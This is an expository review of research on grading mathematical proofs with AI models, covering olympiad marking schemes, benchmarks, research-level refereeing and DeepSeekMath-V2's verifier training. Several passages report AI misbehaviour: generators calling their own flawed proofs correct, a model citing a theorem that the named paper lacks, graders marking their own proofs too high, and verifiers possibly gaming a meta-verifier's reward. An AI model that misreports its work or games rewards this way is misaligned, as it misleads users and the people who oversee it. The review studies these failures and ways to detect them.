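A proof judged "wrong" may miss one easy case or make no progress at all. Olympiad graders distinguish the two by giving partial credit. At the IMO, each of the six problems is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that the great majority of solutions get either 5 to 7 points, for an essentially correct proof, or 0 to 2, if the problem remains unsolved.

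### Marking schemes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example of a marking scheme, for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that any polynomial with certain properties has a root that is not a real number. The scheme awards:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
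- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots

The scheme also gives at most 3 points to a proof that stops after finding the shared zero, and at most 5 to a proof with a flawed final argument, even if its parts add up to more. Checking a few specific polynomials earns no points.

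A grader can reject a proof for one fatal error, but to give partial credit it must also judge how far the correct parts go towards a full solution. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that this is hard for a model that cannot complete the proof using the proof's own approach, even if the model can solve the problem another way. The points are also partly a convention, so a grader without the marking scheme has to guess whether a partial result is worth 2 points or 3.

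A grading scheme usually covers only the one or two most common approaches. Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a guide and to credit valid alternatives. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train the Nemotron model for olympiads, includes a grading prompt with a similar rule. The prompt tells the grader to award points for "equivalent milestones" reached by a different method, but none for steps that the writer probably intended but left out.

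Pass-or-fail results also depend on which mark counts as a pass. When Naik and colleagues counted proofs worth 6 or 7 points as correct, instead of only those worth 7, the balanced accuracy of most of their verifiers changed.

### Accurate averages in IMO-Bench

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of tests called IMO-Bench in November 2025. One of them, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Human experts marked 840 solutions that 14 public models wrote for these problems.

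The team also built an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. It can award only four marks: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for an incorrect attempt, while the experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

For each model, Luong and colleagues compared the grader's average mark with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line. For 170 internal systems that the company developed while preparing for IMO 2025, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

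The grader therefore ranks models much as experts do. It can do this while getting many single marks wrong, as in this invented example with five proofs by each of two models:

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Proof 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, expert | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Model A, grader | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Model B, expert | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
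| Model B, grader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 |

The grader gets both averages exactly right, even though eight of its ten marks are wrong. Its marks are off by 2.8 points on average, but the overmarking and undermarking cancel out. Random errors cancel more reliably over more proofs. If single marks are typically off by 2 points in random directions, an average over 30 problems is off by about 2/√30, or 0.4.

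A correlation can also be high when a grader's errors all go in one direction and so do not cancel out. If a grader gave every proof exactly one point too many, every model's average would rise by one point, but the correlation would still be 1.

### Errors on single proofs

Luong and colleagues also compared the grader's marks with the experts' on each of the 840 solutions, using a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of expert and grader categories occurs. The most common confusion was between incorrect attempts and partial progress. These categories are only one point apart, so mixing them up hardly changes an average, but giving partial credit to a failed attempt depends mostly on telling them apart.

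*Hyperagents* (2026), in which an AI system automatically searched for a better grader, reports a later test of ProofAutoGrader. ProofAutoGrader recognised 91.67% of the fully correct proofs. Of the proofs that people had graded as partial, it labelled 47 as partial and 137 as incorrect. The new grader labelled 72 of them as partial, but recognised 6 percentage points fewer of the fully correct proofs.

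Some of ProofAutoGrader's errors were much larger than one point. In one problem, four positive numbers satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, and the task is to prove another inequality. A model's proof correctly used the fact that 2(x + y + z + t) is also at least 8 times the fourth root of xyzt, but then concluded that 8 times the fourth root is at least xyzt. This does not follow, because knowing that both quantities are at most 2(x + y + z + t) does not show which is larger. For 10, 2, 1 and 1, the product is 20 and 8 times its fourth root is about 16.9. The expert gave the proof 0 points, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step.

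In a geometry problem, a model's solution differed from the reference. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but it followed easily once the condition was added. The expert gave the solution 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader graded it 0 as fundamentally flawed. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human markers whenever individual marks matter.

Average automatic marks can also be inaccurate for particular systems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which presents a method for writing proofs with Gemini models, found that automatic and blind expert marks agreed closely on its own proofs. It also notes that the two differed in IMO-Bench for Google's Deep Think models and one other proof-writing system.

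### Grading without a reference solution

IMO-GradingBench, which Naik et al. and Grayzel used to test verdicts, was originally made to test grading. All its solutions are to the advanced problems, and they fall into four categories of roughly equal size. The grader sees only the problem and the proof, and must assign the proof to a category.

| Grader | Correct category | Average error |
|---|---|---|
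| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |

Random guessing would pick the right category about 25% of the time. The average error compares the mark for the chosen category with the expert's mark. If this error is a percentage of the full 7 points, the best result, 18.4%, is about 1.3 points. A grader that always picked the right category would still have an error of 3.9%, because it can award only 7, 6, 1 or 0.

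Graders may have chosen some wrong categories because the labels were unclear, not because they misunderstood the mathematics. Luong and colleagues counted expert marks of 4 to 6 as "almost" and 1 to 3 as "partial", but the prompt described the categories only in words, such as "almost correct but contains minor errors". A grader that understood a 4-point proof perfectly could still have put it in the wrong category.

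Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst here, yet ProofAutoGrader, which had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93, uses the same model. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast to averaging ProofAutoGrader's results over 30 problems and giving it a reference solution and marking guidelines. Their results do not show how much the extra information matters by itself.

### What the reference and the marking scheme add

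Ma and colleagues measured this directly with ProofBench, a collection of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. It is separate from IMO-ProofBench. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts found about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

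Five experts used the schemes to mark the proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six models then marked the same proofs with different information. The table shows how many points their marks differed from the experts' on average:

| Grader | Proof only | With reference | With marking scheme | With both |
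|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader far more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too many, and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with more information. Its marks were too close together because it could not measure how much progress a proof had made.

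Giving the graders the reference as well as the marking scheme improved only o3's marks, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. All six graders gave higher marks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This brought o3's average almost exactly into line with the experts', because it had marked 0.38 points too low with the scheme alone. Four of the other graders had already marked too high, and GPT-5 went from marking slightly too low to marking too high.

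The scheme helps partly because it gives the grader the experts' conventions. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme instead of the one the experts used, its marks became less accurate, even when the same model had written the new scheme from the same prompt. A grader with its own reasonable scheme can therefore appear less accurate than it is.

### Repeated grading and the remaining errors

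ProofGrader, the team's best grader, runs o3 five times with the reference and the marking scheme and takes the median mark. Taking the median of five runs reduces the average error from 0.981 points for a single run to 0.926, a reduction of 0.055, compared with about 0.7 from the reference and scheme together.

ProofGrader's marks were within one point of the experts' 77.7% of the time, so more than a fifth were off by at least two points, enough to turn an essentially solved problem into a partial attempt. Ma and colleagues inspected its larger errors and found that it sometimes gave credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but whose central claims were false. It also sometimes deducted points twice for the same flaw or required too much detail.

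A grader can also favour particular models. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. Averaging a model's marks does not remove this kind of error, so it could distort a ranking. The proofs themselves may be part of the cause, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also marked Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's.

### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

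Partial-credit marks are more useful than correct-or-incorrect verdicts for choosing among several imperfect proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts marked all 464. A grader then picked one proof per problem. The proofs picked by ProofGrader, which gives marks, averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Picking by the experts' own marks gave 4.62, the highest possible average.

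ProofGrader thus closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the experts. Giving marks helps when all 16 proofs are incomplete, because an accurate binary grader rejects every one and has no basis for choosing, while a grader that gives marks can still pick a proof worth 3 points over one worth 0. The reference solution and marking scheme also helped. A version of o3 that gave marks without them chose much worse proofs than ProofGrader did.

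In the tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, comparing proofs in pairs worked better than marking each one separately. Here ProofGrader did better than both a knockout tournament and a comparison of every pair, probably because its marking scheme gives it a fixed standard for each proof. In the earlier tests, o4-mini marked proofs without a marking scheme.

The method only works on problems that someone has already solved, because the reference and the scheme both come from a solution. It is therefore better suited to producing training rewards than to choosing among proofs of an open problem.

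### Marking schemes that the grader writes

Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether a model can grade well by writing its own marking scheme. They used 385 solutions to IMO and USAMO problems from 2025, taken from the MathArena platform, and 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO shortlist. Their system, RefGrader, works in five steps:

1. It sorts reference solutions from an online forum into groups with similar approaches.
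2. It finds the group closest to the proof.
3. It breaks the reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof and awards the points that the correct parts have earned.

One version awards points for each intermediate result that the proof establishes. Another gives more points to the ideas that are hardest to think of. The table shows the average error in points, along with the error from giving every proof the average mark:

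| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Basic marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Points for difficult ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |

A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both sets than giving every proof the same mark. It almost never awarded fewer than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. Its marks still correlated with the human ones (0.67 on MathArena). It separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but was poor at judging how much credit an incomplete proof deserved.

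As in ProofBench, the reference solution alone helped Gemini only a little, and most of the improvement came with a marking scheme. The grader can write the scheme itself from reference solutions and reuse it for every proof that takes a similar approach.

Running the same method several times and averaging the marks did not consistently improve grading, except with the version that rewards difficult ideas. This fits the small gain in ProofBench. Averaging removes random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a grader that gives incomplete outlines too much credit every time. Averaging the marks from four different methods cut the error on the shortlist problems to 1.11 points.

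### Perfect scores at IMO 2026

Models now write much better olympiad proofs than those in these collections. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. RedNote said that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions. Huawei also announced a perfect score that week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

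Anthropic used models as the main graders of Claude Opus 5's solutions to the IMO 2026 problems, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Another model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against public solutions. Claude Opus 5 then wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview judged each solution independently, and a solution passed only if all three accepted it.

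The panel accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The total of 42 was above the 29 needed for a gold medal.

The six human marks are good evidence about Claude Opus 5 as a generator but weak evidence about the panel as a grader. They show that the panel wrongly rejected none of six valid proofs. If it accepted each valid proof with probability q, it would accept six in a row with probability q⁶, which is still 5% when q is 0.61, so its true positive rate could be well below 100%. If all 24 solutions were valid and the verdicts were independent, the same calculation would put the rate above about 88%.

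The experts found no flawed proof among the six they marked, so their marks can't be used to estimate how often the panel rejects flawed proofs. A panel that accepted everything would have produced the same result. The other 18 solutions are probably mostly valid too, but the main evidence for this is that the generator got all six marked solutions right.

Perfect proofs cannot test partial credit either. Correlation measures how two sets of marks vary together, so it is undefined when every mark is 7.

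### Creating proofs worth partial credit

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took the reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, chose a target mark and planted errors that should reduce the score to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions.

The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their marks differed by an average of 0.62 points. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the human marks, as with verdicts.

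The team also measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Here "by chance" means that each marker gives the same mix of marks as before, but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance agreement. Unlike a correlation, it falls if one marker is consistently too generous. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76, higher than that of any of the 20 models tested.

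The paper's own grader uses a model to write an argument for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair the arguments are, and most often revisits the marks that look most promising or that it has rarely examined. This method raised kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader and cut the error by 14%.

The tests cover only six problems, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, as Pandit and colleagues warned about step checking. Each flawed proof also started as a reference solution, so it follows an approach the marking scheme already covers, and the tests leave out unfamiliar approaches like the geometry solution that ProofAutoGrader marked 0 and an expert marked 6.

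## Judging university and research-level proofs

Olympiad proofs need little more than school mathematics, and a grader can usually consult an official solution. University proofs rely on named theorems and skip steps that specialists consider routine, so the grader also has to decide what a proof may leave out. At research level, an argument may depend on papers that few people know well.

Kong and colleagues tested the same models on both proving and checking. The latest version of *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, contains 245 problems to prove, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. It also contains 888 model-written proofs to judge, which experts with doctoral-level training labelled.

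### Fatal and recoverable errors

One of the 888 proofs tries to show that the circle has the smallest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It looks for curves whose perimeter stays the same, to first order, under small changes that preserve the area. Any such curve has constant curvature, so it is a circle. Step 5 makes a small mistake about the direction of a vector. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest curve, but this does not follow because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. For example, the function x³ has exactly one stationary point, at 0, but no minimum.

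The expert marked step 5 as a recoverable error, since it is easy to repair, and step 9 as a fatal one. Models often make a recoverable error before a fatal one, so Kong and colleagues had the experts read past the first error. A checker that had to name only the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, would get full credit for naming step 5, even if it missed step 9.

The scoring instructions count a proof as incorrect even if all its errors are recoverable. The short proof about n³ − n, whose one false claim is easy to repair, would fail. A verifier that accepts such a proof gets no credit, even if it detected the error and judged it harmless. Kong and colleagues do not give separate rates for recoverable and other errors, but they classified the faults in 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. In 11 of these, the proof cited the wrong earlier step for a correct statement.

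### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

A verifier can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. To allow for this, Kong and colleagues used meta-verification, which checks a verifier's stated reasons as well as its verdict. The model gpt-oss-120b compares each verifier's report with the expert's and awards:

- 1 point for the right verdict with all the relevant errors and no significant false objections
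- 0.75 for finding the first fatal error but missing lesser ones or adding a few false objections
- 0.5 for the right verdict with mostly wrong reasons
- 0 for the wrong verdict

This comparison takes little mathematical skill because the expert's analysis is available. gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The table gives results for six of the models, with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort. The TPR and TNR are for verdicts alone.

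| Model | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1, verdicts | Balanced F1, with reasons | Proved, undergraduate | Proved, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 | 54.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 | 46.5% | 17.8% |
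| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 | 44.5% | 28.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 | 20.5% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best score when reasons count, a balanced F1 of 65.1. Chance on this measure is 33, lower than the 50 a reader might expect, because a verifier that tossed a coin and gave irrelevant reasons would have a TPR of 50% and a TNR of 25%.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons were usually right. Dividing its TNR with reasons (35.0) by its TNR for verdicts gives an average credit of 0.92 per correct rejection, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.5.

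By contrast, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' error analysis, 94 of them because it applied too strict a standard. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as errors. For example, it rejected a valid proof about stability because the proof used a standard linear approximation without deriving it again. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

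Kong and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many in other models' proofs. They conclude that a model can avoid an error when writing and still miss it when reading. That may be true, but the evidence is limited. Reasoning errors made up 66% of the faults GPT-5.5 missed and 61% of those Intern missed, even though the two verifiers differ greatly in strictness. The percentages would be similar if reasoning errors were just the most common faults in the collection.

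### Proving and checking the same problems

A model's proving and checking scores are hard to compare if the problems differ in difficulty. Kong and colleagues therefore looked separately at 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both parts of the benchmark. Each model tried to prove all 31 and judged 91 existing proofs of them. The comparison has eleven rows for ten models, because GPT-5.5 appears at two levels of reasoning effort. These are seven of the rows, with reasons counted:

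| Model | Proved | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 21.8% | 96.1% | 33.7% | 49.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

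The correlations compare rankings, so 1 means that two rankings are identical and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Across all eleven rows, proving ability has a correlation of 0.784 with TNR, −0.492 with TPR and 0.214 with balanced F1. Better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, but also more of the valid ones. Balanced F1 combines the two rates, so the gain and the loss largely cancel. For example, GPT-5.5's TNR is 30 points higher than Intern's and its TPR is 43 points lower, but its balanced F1 is only 8 points higher. GLM-5.2 proved far fewer problems than GPT-5.5 but had the highest balanced F1, because neither of its rates was low.

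Kong and colleagues take the 0.784 as a sign that detecting critical errors is closely related to constructing rigorous proofs. Strictness could explain part of that figure. A stricter verifier will have a higher TNR and a lower TPR, even if it is no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Scoring the reasons for a rejection only partly corrects for this, because a rejection with mostly wrong reasons still gets half a point.

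### Testing the correlations

The sample has only 91 proofs, and the published rates imply that 46 of them are valid, so each valid proof changes the TPR by about two percentage points. With only eleven rows, the rough 95% range is about 0.3 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.784 and about −0.5 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.214. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the two GPT-5.5 rows as independent.

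GPT-5.5 also has a large influence on the result. Its TPR was 79% on the full set of 888 proofs but only 53% on these 91, so it rejected almost half of the valid doctoral-level proofs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without it gives a different picture:

| Rows included | With TNR | With TPR | With balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.78 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Only one row for GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 0.74 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
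| No GPT-5.5 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.61 |

The link between proving ability and rejecting invalid proofs weakens but remains. Better provers' tendency to reject valid proofs almost disappears, and the link between proving ability and balanced F1 becomes fairly strong. On the whole benchmark, with GPT-5.5 included, undergraduate proving scores correlate at 0.60 with balanced F1 for verdicts and reasons. The finding that proving ability hardly predicts overall checking ability therefore depends heavily on how one model judged a few dozen valid proofs.

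Kong and colleagues had Intern judge each candidate proof several times, then kept those on which its verdicts varied and discarded those that were trivial to judge. The error rates are therefore likely to be higher than on ordinary proofs. Because the selection depended on Intern's uncertainty, it may also have raised or lowered the error rates of Intern and models that make similar mistakes, relative to those of other models.

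The proving scores also have a weakness, because they come from a verifier that the team trained, not from experts. On 94 proofs held out from training, this verifier accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. Some of its training examples of correct work were repaired proofs that strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had approved. If the verifier learned to apply those models' standards, it may favour the explicit style that strict verifiers require. That would make strict models look like better provers and raise the correlation with TNR.

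### Inflated grades

Models were also more generous than experts when they gave university proofs marks instead of verdicts. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs by five models of 272 problems in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory. Over more than 1,000 hours, 48 experts marked the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Seven models then marked the same proofs. One of these models, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of the proofs.

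The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, with 72.2%, partly because its errors offset each other. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. In every 1,000 proofs, it would wrongly accept about 128 and wrongly reject about 83, so it would misjudge about 211 even though its pass rate is off by less than 5 points. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, still accepted 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

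The judges graded some fields more leniently than others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average, while in complex analysis Grok 4's and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.15 and 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial proofs for looking rigorous, and that experts let proofs skip steps in standard integrals that models require.

Part of the difference between fields could arise even if a judge had the same error rates in every field. Experts passed 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in combinatorics and all of its proofs on differential equations. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates would pass about 53% of the combinatorics proofs and 88% of the differential equations proofs, so it would look lenient in combinatorics and harsh in differential equations. Average bias by field cannot separate this effect from a real difference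 in standards.

More detailed instructions did not improve agreement with the experts. GPT-5.2 Pro marked the proofs once for general mathematical correctness and once with a rubric that also penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its marks had a correlation with the experts' marks of 0.69 under the first standard and 0.67 under the second. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore such instructions. The experts had used only the first standard, so a judge that followed the second faithfully should have agreed with them less. The result does not conflict with the large benefit from marking schemes in Ma and colleagues' tests, which compared grading with a scheme to grading without one.

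### How referees judged research-level answers

For research problems, the best available labels come from specialists. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe its second round, in June 2026. Four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 answers. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict:

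| Verdict | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only disagreements about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that cannot clearly be saved | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure where to draw the line between minor and major revisions, so the editors told them that a revision was minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix the error that they saw no need to check the correction. Under Kong and colleagues' scoring, a proof with such an error would fail.

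*From Solvers to Research* notes that the figure of seven problems passed out of ten combines all four systems, counting each problem that at least one system passed. The best single system, ProofCouncil, passed on six and gave no answer to another because of a technical failure.

An answer could pass without solving the whole problem. One problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil settled it for every p above 1/3 and for some other values, including 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The answer passed because what it proved was correct and partly new. The contributors' own solution was also incomplete.

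### Errors that only specialists may notice

The referees often found that an answer explained routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. In a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the result in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

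A verifier that reads only the proof would find no false step in that derivation. It would have to look up the paper, which is rarely necessary for an olympiad proof. In another answer, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere (it could fail on a set of measure zero). The difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-specialist would have trouble spotting it. The three academic systems tried to check their citations automatically, but Abouzaid and colleagues still found many failures.

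Referees sometimes disagreed, as when they debated whether one answer about matroids deserved rejection or major revisions. The answer relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature, which the referees thought was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the answer.

These specialists usually took less time to judge an answer than the contributors had taken to solve the problem. Three of the contributed proofs took several days, four to five weeks and four to five months, respectively. One problem was an exception, because its contributors found a counterexample within a few hours. The referees met for two days, and each problem had three referees, with up to four answers to read. They had the contributors' solutions to help them, and their reports compare the answers with these.

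Even so, Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Abouzaid named the difficulty of checking the answers as one of the main findings. Some correct answers were so oddly written that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that a model's answer may also contain a crucial mistake deep inside a long calculation, where a reader can easily miss it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote all ten answers for $117, while refereeing the full set took 30 specialists two days.

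### Models as referees

Barkallah and colleagues used the referees' reports to test whether a model could find the same errors. They excluded one system, whose proofs had many errors each, and kept only answers on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors. A verifier had to quote the faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it.

GPT-5.5 could search the web for definitions and cited results, but could not open the site with the referee reports. Reading each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one of them. When it first rewrote the proof as self-contained blocks and checked them separately, it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched an error. Repeating the block-by-block check several times raised the share of errors found to 71%, while repeating the whole-proof check hardly changed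 its result. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini had caught a larger share of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but it did not have to give the right reason there.

The test has only three valid proofs, too few to show how often GPT-5.5 rejects correct research. It also leaves out the disputed answers, which are probably the hardest to judge. A larger collection by the same team contains 100 research papers whose authors later corrected an error. After eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both methods had missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

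*SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the worst problem in each proof from 0 to 10, which avoided having to set a pass mark for the test. The flawed proofs came from withdrawn submissions to a machine learning conference, and the others were proofs that reviewers had called correct. A flawed proof got a higher score than one of the others with probability 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. The model could tell the two groups apart fairly well, but a user would still have to choose a threshold, and would then pass some flawed proofs and reject some correct ones.

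It therefore matters who judged an answer. Ansatz, a research system described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), recorded passes on all ten second-round problems. Nine were full solutions that a model verifier accepted, and the tenth was a partial answer to the question about p. ProofCouncil's six passes came from human referees, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

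First Proof changed its scoring for the third round, in October 2026. Incorrect answers could now receive negative marks, while blank answers and those presented as partial received zero for correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models, solved nine of the ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The referees graded citations separately and found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

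## Training verifiers and combining their verdicts

Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so a verifier that works on one generation may fail on the next. Developers can train the verifier on new labelled proofs or combine several verdicts on the same proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek did both in November 2025, as Shao, Luo and colleagues describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025).

### The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

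The team collected 17,503 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs, and experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier then read these proofs without a reference solution, listed any faults and gave its own score. Its reward was

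1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

Under this reward, the verifier can receive full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the fault. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier received little or no reward when it invented a fault.

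With meta-verification added to training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. It is uncertain whether the analyses really improved, because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the ratings. The verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

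### Rewarding a prover for admitting its errors

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a generator. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

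The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and on how the meta-verifier rates its reasons. These are the highest rewards the generator can earn in six cases:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

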